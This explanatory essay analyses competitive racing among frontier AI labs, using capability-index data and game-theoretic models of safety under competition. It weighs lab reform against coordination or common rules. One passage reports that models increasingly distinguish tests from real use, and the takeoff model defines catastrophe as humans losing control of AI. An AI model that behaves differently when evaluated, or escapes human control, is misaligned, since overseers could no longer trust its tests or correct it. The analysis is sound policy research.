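# Racing among AI developers, and whether reform inside each lab can end it

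## What the race is, and the two places where it could be changed

Racing dynamics are the pressure on each AI company to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The companies in this race, called frontier developers or labs, train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI also compete from the United States, as do Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek from China.

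Competition usually serves customers well, but testing a powerful AI model before release takes time, and a firm that takes the time may lose ground to one that skips it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the literature on AI risk, classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", a condition that makes other dangers, such as a cyberattack or a system that pursues the wrong goal, more likely and more severe. It lists corporate indifference, the acceptance of known risks for the sake of profit, as a separate amplifier. The distinction is useful because whether better companies would end the race depends a good deal on why firms cut corners. An indifferent firm might do so even without rivals, while a conscientious firm might do so only because it has them.

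Developers compete for customers, capital, skilled staff and the technical lead, and success in one tends to bring success in the others. The competition for customers is the easiest to observe. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, and Alibaba released one in between, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' announcements. Anthropic charged a fifth less for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, than for the previous version. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at that same price.

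Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, values each firm at roughly $1.2 trillion, and reports that each has committed to spend at least $750 billion on computing power. These figures are a commentator's tally rather than company accounts, but if they are roughly right, neither firm can easily afford a slow year.

### How close the competitors are

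Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has stayed on top for a hundred days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, seventeen models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

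That count includes the times a firm's new model overtook its own earlier one. According to the developers listed in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another nine times over the same period, always between OpenAI and either Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some of these leads were too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the June data and 0.8 points behind it in the September data, which had slightly revised scores.

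The September data also show how many firms were close to the frontier. The last column below converts each gap into time, using Epoch's estimate that the frontier advances by 14 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Best model, 1 September 2026 | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | under 1 |
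| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | about 4 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | about 5 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | about 5 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | about 6 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | about 6 |

Five American and three Chinese companies were within about half a year of each other. The Chinese firms have never led this index. In an earlier comparison, using data from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that they trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K3's lag is near the short end of that range. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which uses a different measure, put the gap between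 the two countries' top models at 2.7%.

Rankings from November 2026 differ on who is in front. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google held the first three places in the last week of the month and Fable 5.2 came eighth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary. The best Chinese model ranked 22nd on Arena but was only 39 rating points behind the leader. On the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means users would prefer the leader in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. Votes measure taste as much as capability, so this is weaker evidence than test scores.

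Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the overall frontier by four months on average, up from three in its previous study. This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the older leader is significantly better. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is closer to seven months of progress at the current pace. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading labs do not always release their best work. Even so, a lab that stopped for most of a year while others continued might restart to find a free model about as good as its own.

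### Why two firms that prefer caution both hurry

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the pressure works. Two firms share a market worth 100. If they move at the same pace, each earns 50. If one hurries and the other is careful, the hurried firm earns 80 and the careful one 20. Each firm that hurries also risks accidents, with expected damage of 20 to itself, 20 to its rival (for instance, through lost public trust in the industry) and 40 to people outside both firms. The firms' own results are as follows.

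| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| Firm A hurries | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 60 by hurrying and 50 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 10 by hurrying and nothing by being careful. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by hurrying, and the same is true for B. So both firms hurry, even if neither is reckless or mistaken, and they get 10 each, although each would prefer the 50 it would get if both were careful. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice.

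The table omits the damage to the public because neither firm pays for it. An externality is a cost that one party's action imposes on others and that the party does not count when deciding what to do. In the example, each firm that hurries causes accident damage of 60 to others (20 to the rival and 40 to the public) to gain 10 for itself.

Unlike these two firms, real labs compete repeatedly, so one can answer another's caution with its own, and they don't know how large the damage would be. The example also leaves out how the risk might change as the number of competitors grows, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied in a well-known model.

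### Changing the firms, or changing the relation between them

One way to intervene is internal reform, a change inside a developer. It comes in two forms that people often confuse. A lab can change its practices, such as by adopting better tests, tighter security or more safety staff. It can also change its aims, meaning what it is ultimately trying to achieve and for whom, usually through its ownership or its board's duties. The effect of either reform depends greatly on whether it reaches a single lab or every lab.

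Suppose firm A improves its practices so that its haste does half as much damage to everyone, including itself. A still hurries, and its gain from hurrying doubles from 10 to 20 because it suffers less from its own accidents. Firm B's gain from hurrying is unchanged, so B hurries too. The expected damage to outsiders falls from 80 to 60, or to 40 if both firms adopt the better practices. That reduction is well worth having, but both firms still have a reason to race.

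Suppose instead that firm A changes its aims and gives some weight to the damage it causes others. Hurrying gains it 10 and harms others by 60, so any weight above one sixth (counting a loss of 6 to somebody else as worse than a loss of 1 to itself) makes caution the better choice, whatever B does. If only A reforms, A is careful and B hurries, so A gets nothing and B gets 60. This is unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or adding safeguards with no assurance that rivals will do the same. It reduces the damage to outsiders from 80 to 40, at least until A runs out of money or staff. If both firms reform, both are careful, and the race ends without any treaty, regulator or merger, even though they remain rivals and would still like to win. The same reasoning applies to many labs if their payoffs are similar and every one of them passes the threshold.

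That proviso matters a great deal, because the threshold of one sixth depends on the numbers chosen. If the market is worth 200 and an accident does the same damage, hurrying gains a firm 40 and the necessary weight rises to two thirds, so a larger prize requires a company to care much more about the public. The example also leaves out a second difficulty, because it makes the two firms equally dangerous. A lab that cares a great deal about the public and believes its rival is careless may conclude that the public is safest if the lab itself wins, and then hurry because of its good aims.

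The other place to intervene is between the labs, without changing their aims. Coordination is an agreement or rule under which several developers restrain themselves together. In the first version of the example, a penalty of 15 for hurrying would exceed the gain of 10, so both firms would choose caution even if they cared no more about outsiders than before. However, it may be difficult or impossible to detect haste and collect the penalty.

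Consolidation is a reduction in the number of separate frontier developers, through a merger, a joint project or a state project. A single owner of both firms would get a total of 100 if both were careful, 60 if one hurried and 20 if both did, so it would choose caution. But the owner would count only the firms' own losses, not the loss of 40 that each hurried firm imposes on the public. If the merged company gained enough from hurrying, it would hurry even without a competitor.

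Reforming the aims of every serious competitor could therefore end a race in principle, even though a race is a problem between firms. Better safety practice at one lab is a different kind of step, since it might not change how fast any firm chooses to go. Reforming every competitor would be hard, with eight companies in two countries within half a year of the frontier. How hard depends on how large the prize is, how labs respond to one another, and whether a company can keep unusual aims while it competes for capital, all of which are partly empirical questions.

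### How experts assess competition as a risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes no policy recommendations, but its account of current practice bears on competition. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such risk management is still voluntary, so labs largely decide for themselves how careful to be, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. In 2025, several developers could not rule out through testing that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release has become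 harder, in part because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If trustworthy tests now take longer, a lab that waits for them delays its release more than it would have before.

The fullest survey of expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew that field divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

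An expert panel rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. It estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics, with a 95% interval from 12.0 to 21.6. Saeri and colleagues read the results as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while society at large benefits. The panel assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

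The percentages warrant some caution. The experts who gave them were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than good forecasters do. Some had nominated themselves to the panel. When all the experts, whatever their field, each picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

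The experts in the study also estimated the risks in a second scenario, in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The description of those efforts was deliberately short, so one expert may have pictured better safety teams and another a binding treaty. The experts evidently think something can be done about the race, but their answers can't be used to choose between reforming the labs and regulating them.

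## How a rival's presence lowers the safety a developer chooses

Real developers choose among many degrees of caution, unlike the two firms in the earlier example, which could only hurry or be careful. How careful a firm can be without losing the race depends partly on how close its nearest rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that choice, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

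### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect these odds because the losers never finish their AIs.

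Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much less the team values a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a team trailing by 0.2 could draw level by giving up a fifth of full precautions, provided the leader changed nothing. A large μ describes a technology in which skill raises the score much more than skipping precautions does.

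### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI will work. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − e) × s, which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value the follower puts on it. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

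s − D > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could then win with a safety level of 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Losing is also worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to cut safety further. The follower's own safety level is 0.2, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more careful.

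If both teams start out careful, competition lowers their safety step by step. When the leader chooses full safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader can win back the race by cutting its own precautions slightly, the follower cuts again, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.4. Both teams know the odds and dread a disaster, yet they end up with payoffs of 0.4 and 0.2. If the leader had won with full safety, the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5.

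*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) provides a check on the formula. It models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with an element of luck, so that the higher score usually wins but not always. As the role of luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and D/e. This check is useful because the original model, read strictly, also permits less safe outcomes. In that model, a follower that is sure to lose has no stake in how unsafe its own plans are.

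### Which firm's reform makes a difference

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and mention unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. The results below come from extending their model to unequal enmities, which gives a test of internal reform. They are not findings from the original paper.

In the model, making a lab care less about being the winner means lowering its enmity. Lowering the leader's enmity does not change its safety level, because the limit on that level came from comparing the follower's two options, and only the follower's enmity enters that comparison. Even a leader with enmity 0 stays at 0.4, because if it lost, the follower would win with a safety level of 0.2, which is more dangerous.

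The follower's aims, however, strongly affect how safe the leader can be. If the follower's enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, and at 0.2 the leader can be fully safe.

A leader can also try to commit to full safety before the follower chooses. The follower then wins with a safety level of about 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%, but the leader loses the race. Here the leader's aims do affect its choice. With an enmity of 0.5, its expected payoff is 0.4 whether or not it commits, and with any lower enmity it prefers to commit. The commitment is harder to keep, because once the follower has settled on 0.8, the leader could win by slightly reducing its precautions. The plan therefore works only if the follower believes that the leader won't do this.

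Better safety practices can be represented as precautions that slow a lab down less, for instance because the lab has learned to run the same tests in half the time. The table shows the effect of each change when the lead is 0.2 and both enmities start at 0.5.

| Change | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader's enmity falls to 0 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
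| Follower's enmity falls to 0.2 | Leader | 1 | 0% |
| Leader commits to full safety | Follower | 0.8 | 20% |
| Precautions slow the leader half as much | Leader | 1 | 0% |
| Precautions slow the follower half as much | Leader | 0.27 | 73% |
| Precautions slow both half as much | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |

Reducing how much precautions slow development helps most when the leader benefits, because it has the same effect as lengthening the lead. When only the follower benefits, the race becomes more dangerous. The follower could then overtake the leader while staying fairly safe, which makes overtaking more attractive, so the leader has to cut safety further to stay in front. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because it assumes the follower's better practices reduce risk only if the follower wins.

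With more than two firms, the leader's safety is the lowest value of D/e among all its rivals. Suppose the second firm reforms and its enmity falls to 0.2, but a third firm is 0.3 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.6. The leader can then raise its safety only from 0.4 to 0.5. Reform has to change the aims of every rival that is close enough, or hostile enough, to threaten the leader.

The leader's aims matter somewhat again when luck helps decide who wins. If a score advantage of 0.1 gives a team an 88% chance of winning instead of certainty, the chance of disaster in the starting case is about 64%. It falls to about 58% if the leader has enmity 0, and still falls to zero if the follower is indifferent.

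Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because the competitors are old rivals or because losing would do them great harm. A company therefore can't necessarily end it by changing its attitude. A new charter might soften the rivalry, but a lab that has borrowed heavily against future sales would still have a lot to lose by coming second.

### Why more teams mean smaller leads

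If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, the capabilities of n teams are n points placed at random on a line of length μ. These points divide the line into n + 1 segments with the same average length, and the gap between the top two teams is one of those segments. The expected lead is therefore μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join.

With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the expected lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five and 0.22 with eight. If every team's capability is public, the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five and 78% with eight. Epoch AI's index also has eight companies near the frontier, but these percentages aren't estimates for them. The model assumes that each new team is as likely as any other to be the best. A newcomer certain to be far behind wouldn't change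 the lead, and usually wouldn't change the leader's safety.

Adding teams reduces the chance of disaster in only one case, when μ is high and each team knows just its own capability. Weak teams then cut corners, but the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. At lower values of μ, adding teams increases the chance of disaster. A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

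### What teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams in three situations: neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each team knows only its own, or both teams know both.

| | Nobody's capability | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

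In both rows, safety is highest when the teams know nothing. If a team in that position reduces safety, it slightly improves its chance of winning but makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Its best safety level is μ/(e × n), capped at 1. In the first row this equals 1, so neither team reduces safety at all.

A team that learns its own capability can adjust its safety level to match. In the first row it chooses a safety level of half its capability, so weak teams take large risks and the strongest possible team takes none. The winner is then dangerous only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner can be dangerous whenever the teams are close together, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance of a close finish falls as 1/μ, but the chance that both teams are weak falls faster, as 1/μ². Public knowledge is therefore the worst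 case when skill matters a lot. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, as in the second row, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because some teams discover that they are too far apart to be worth racing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how reliably the better score wins. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only if a score advantage of 0.1 gives a team more than roughly a 65% chance of victory. If luck plays a larger role, public knowledge is safer. Two close rivals then have less reason to abandon their precautions, because it barely improves their odds, while weak teams that can't see their rivals are slower to become careful.

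Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War history to illustrate how information about a rival can calm a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built its own in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and learned that the Soviets had four, so better information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect because it revealed a close competitor. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, then gave it priority. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

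Knowledge of AI developers' capabilities is somewhere between private and public. Benchmarks and public releases show roughly where each developer stands, but the leading labs sometimes hold back their best systems. It is also unclear how decisive a small lead in AI would be. The models of racing therefore don't settle whether more openness about capabilities would make the AI race safer. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach an agreement, an effect their calculations leave out.

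### When unsafe conduct spreads

The teams in these models choose a safety level once, after working out what their rivals will do. In an evolutionary model, firms instead copy whatever has succeeded for others, and the model shows which kind of conduct spreads. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built such a model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an early version of the work they later published as *To Regulate or Not*.

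Development takes a fixed number of rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and finishing first brings a large prize. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance at normal speed. Unsafe teams skip that expense and advance faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains, and in any round they may be caught and lose that round's benefit. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

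If the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs to reach it is 100. Two safe teams split the prize, so each gets 50 per round. Two unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of the time, so each gets 75 per round if no disaster occurs. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, and the safe team gets nothing.

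All teams do better when everyone is safe than when everyone is unsafe if the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, because 50 is then more than 75 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. For safe conduct to spread, however, a safe team must also do better on average than an unsafe one when each is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. The safe team's average is 25 and the unsafe team's is 112.5 before allowing for disaster, so the risk must exceed 78%. If an unsafe team is v times as fast as a safe one, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v).

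When the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads even though every team would be better off if all were safe. In Han and colleagues' simulations of a 100-round race, 81% of teams were unsafe at a disaster risk of 75%, and almost none were at 90%. In a short race, it doesn't help for a team to start safe and then copy its rival, because it falls behind in the first round and can't catch up by copying. Adding more teams widens the 33% to 78% range, because one unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

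In a race lasting a million rounds, by contrast, the prize is small compared with the benefits along the way, so a conditionally safe team loses almost nothing by starting out careful. At the same disaster risk of 75%, unsafe teams made up only 13% or 20% of the total, depending on how often others detected unsafe work. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs outside rewards or penalties, while in a long one mutual caution can largely sustain itself. They also suggest that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions, since firms act on how close they think the finish is.

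In a short race against an unsafe rival, a lab that reforms alone gains nothing by being cautious, so other firms have no reason to imitate it.

Han and colleagues also warn that when the risk is below the lower threshold, regulation would hold back a beneficial gain in speed. That advice depends on their model's narrow assumption that a disaster harms only the unsafe team. If it also harmed the public, society would be better off with safe teams even when the risk was well below 33%. The firms' incentives would not change, so they would choose badly over a wider range of risks than in the model.

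### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, recruited online, played a similar game in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50% longer and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe steps, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

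The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rival's behaviour did predict their choices. For a player who was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead chose unsafe steps less often, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move, and then only barely.

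Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in analyses they had not planned, so the results need to be replicated. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who suffered them, and volunteers playing a short game for modest sums may decide differently from company boards. Still, the experiment somewhat supports the idea that caution depends on what a rival does, even among people with no particular taste for risk.

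### What the models leave out

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues both leave out what the public could lose, and both assume a single finish line. In AI the lead has changed hands repeatedly, and firms that came second have stayed in business. Losing one round may therefore matter less than the models imply, at least until a system arrives that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Both models also treat the amount by which precautions slow development as fixed, although safety research might reduce it during the race.

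A longer lead may not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower holds back from using the technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this line of work implies that a wider gap increases the danger when the rivals are very hostile, which is the opposite of what the D/e formula implies.

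The largest omission in Armstrong and colleagues' model is time. Each team chooses only once, so teams can't slow down together, watch each other and speed up again if one of them cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to an all-out race. In some outcomes, firms that are level with each other pause until safety work has caught up. Gan notes in summarising the results that hidden capabilities make this pacing harder to sustain. Secrecy can therefore make a race safer when each firm chooses only once, but more dangerous when the firms could otherwise have kept each other in check.

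## The prize and the shared risk as reasons to speed up

A racing lab has two reasons to hurry that a single body setting the pace for every lab would not have. Finishing early improves its chance of leading the market, and much of the danger its speed creates falls on its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, separates these reasons in a model that tracks capability and danger month by month. The distinction helps in judging internal reform because a lab that lost interest in market leadership might still disregard the risk it imposes on others.

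### Compute, capability and danger

In a hypothetical case, three identical labs go through a takeoff period, in which better AI speeds up AI research itself. The period starts when AI can do all the software engineering that the research needs and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning that humans lose control of AI. Both numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The paper offers them only "for the sake of example".

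Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, these take 45%, 50% and 5%. Each lab chooses one share for capability research and keeps it throughout. Safety research stays at 5%, so any compute taken from capability research goes to serving customers.

A lab that cuts the share of its compute that goes to research from 50% to 25% finishes the takeoff period after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is proportionally smaller than the cut for two reasons. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, and installed compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a slower lab has more of it in the later stages.

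The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazards over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the same takeoff model to a single lab and explains its two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up every month an AI model is in use, because the model has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly a lab does it. At full speed, each kind accounts for half the total danger. Three quarters of the danger falls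 in the second half of the capability range, which a lab at full speed crosses in the last three months.

Safety knowledge reduces both kinds:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. With 5% of compute in safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a month of learning cuts all later hazard by about 8% and a year cuts it by about 64%. A slower lab therefore has more safety knowledge by the time it reaches any given capability.

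If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize, representing commercial leadership, that is worth three times as much as that business. Each month that a lab finishes ahead of a rival raises its odds against that rival by about 8%, so a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins with a probability of 55% instead of 33%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Every lab adds to the danger until it finishes, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner's precautions affected the risk.

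### What a month of delay is worth

How far a lab should slow down depends on how much danger it avoids by waiting. Gan measures this by the value of a month, V, which is how much cumulative hazard falls when labs do slightly less research and finish one month later. A value of 1% means the extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

If all three labs cut their research share from 50% to 25%, they finish 4.1 months later and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 1.08, an average reduction of about 0.076 per month of delay.

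At a research share of 50%, waiting one more month lowers cumulative hazard by about 10.8% because the labs know more about safety, but raises it by about 2.6% because dangerous models are in use for longer. The net reduction is about 8.3%, allowing for rounding. It falls as the labs slow down, to about 6.8% at a research share of 25%, because the knowledge they have already gained leaves less danger to remove.

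This benefit depends entirely on safety research making progress. If the labs learned nothing from that research, a month of delay would only prolong their exposure, and V would be negative. Nobody in the model would then want to slow down, with or without a common rule.

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

The pace a racing lab settles on depends on what it would gain and lose by finishing one month later while its rivals kept their pace. In Gan's main case, the number of labs, N, is 3. The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25%, which is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. The advantage from a month's head start, k, is 0.075, and the prize's share of the industry's total value, p, is one half.

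The lab's delay reduces only the danger from its own research, which is one Nth of the industry's total. The gain is therefore V/N.

The lab also waits a month longer for its payoff, which costs it r, or 0.25%.

Finally, the lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. If the lab's ordinary business is worth 1, the prize is worth 3, and a one-third chance of winning it brings the lab's expected total to 2. Losing 1.67 percentage points of that chance lowers that total by 0.05, or 2.5%. The general formula for this loss is k(N − 1)p/N.

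The lab stops speeding up when the gain from waiting equals the two costs:

V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition for a racing lab:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

A common rule, one limit on the speed of capability research that binds every developer, changes the calculation. All the labs finish a month later, so the whole of V counts and nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost to the labs is the later payoff, so a rule chosen to maximise their joint value stops at:

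V = r

With three labs, the racing condition has three parts. Impatience contributes 0.25% a month, as it does under a common rule. The externality in this model adds 0.50%, because each lab ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. The prize adds 7.5%. A racing lab therefore waits another month only if the delay would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3%, while labs under a common rule would wait for any reduction above 0.25%.

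### What this means for three labs

Gan also considers labs that choose separately but whose chance of winning the prize doesn't depend on speed, as in a lottery. The prize term then disappears, and the labs stop at V = Nr, or 0.75%.

| | Stops when V falls to | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
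| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the first row, in which racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and sets k to make that the equilibrium. Impatience and the externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3%, and in the model the prize accounts for all the rest. If labs also hurry for other reasons, such as underestimating the danger, the prize's share includes the effect of those reasons too.

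Research continues even at a 0.06% share of a lab's compute, because the total grows rapidly. After 69 months the lab has nearly 3,000 times as much compute as it had at the start, so its research uses more than one and a half times all the compute it began with.

Such a long delay would require rivals abroad to slow down too. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months puts 7.7% of compute into research and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Most of the fall in that chance from 75% to 6% therefore depends on a delay longer than American companies could probably sustain by themselves. The same would be true if they slowed down because their aims had changed.

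### How much of the danger comes from the prize

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. If the contest is removed first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Making labs count the whole danger then closes the remaining 9%.

In the opposite order, the prize appears much less important. Suppose each lab first counts all the danger from its own research, including the part that falls on its rivals, but still competes for the prize. It then stops at V = r + k(N − 1)p/N, which is 2.75%. Research falls to 3.1% of compute, the takeoff lasts about 37 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 33%. Removing the contest then closes only the last 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

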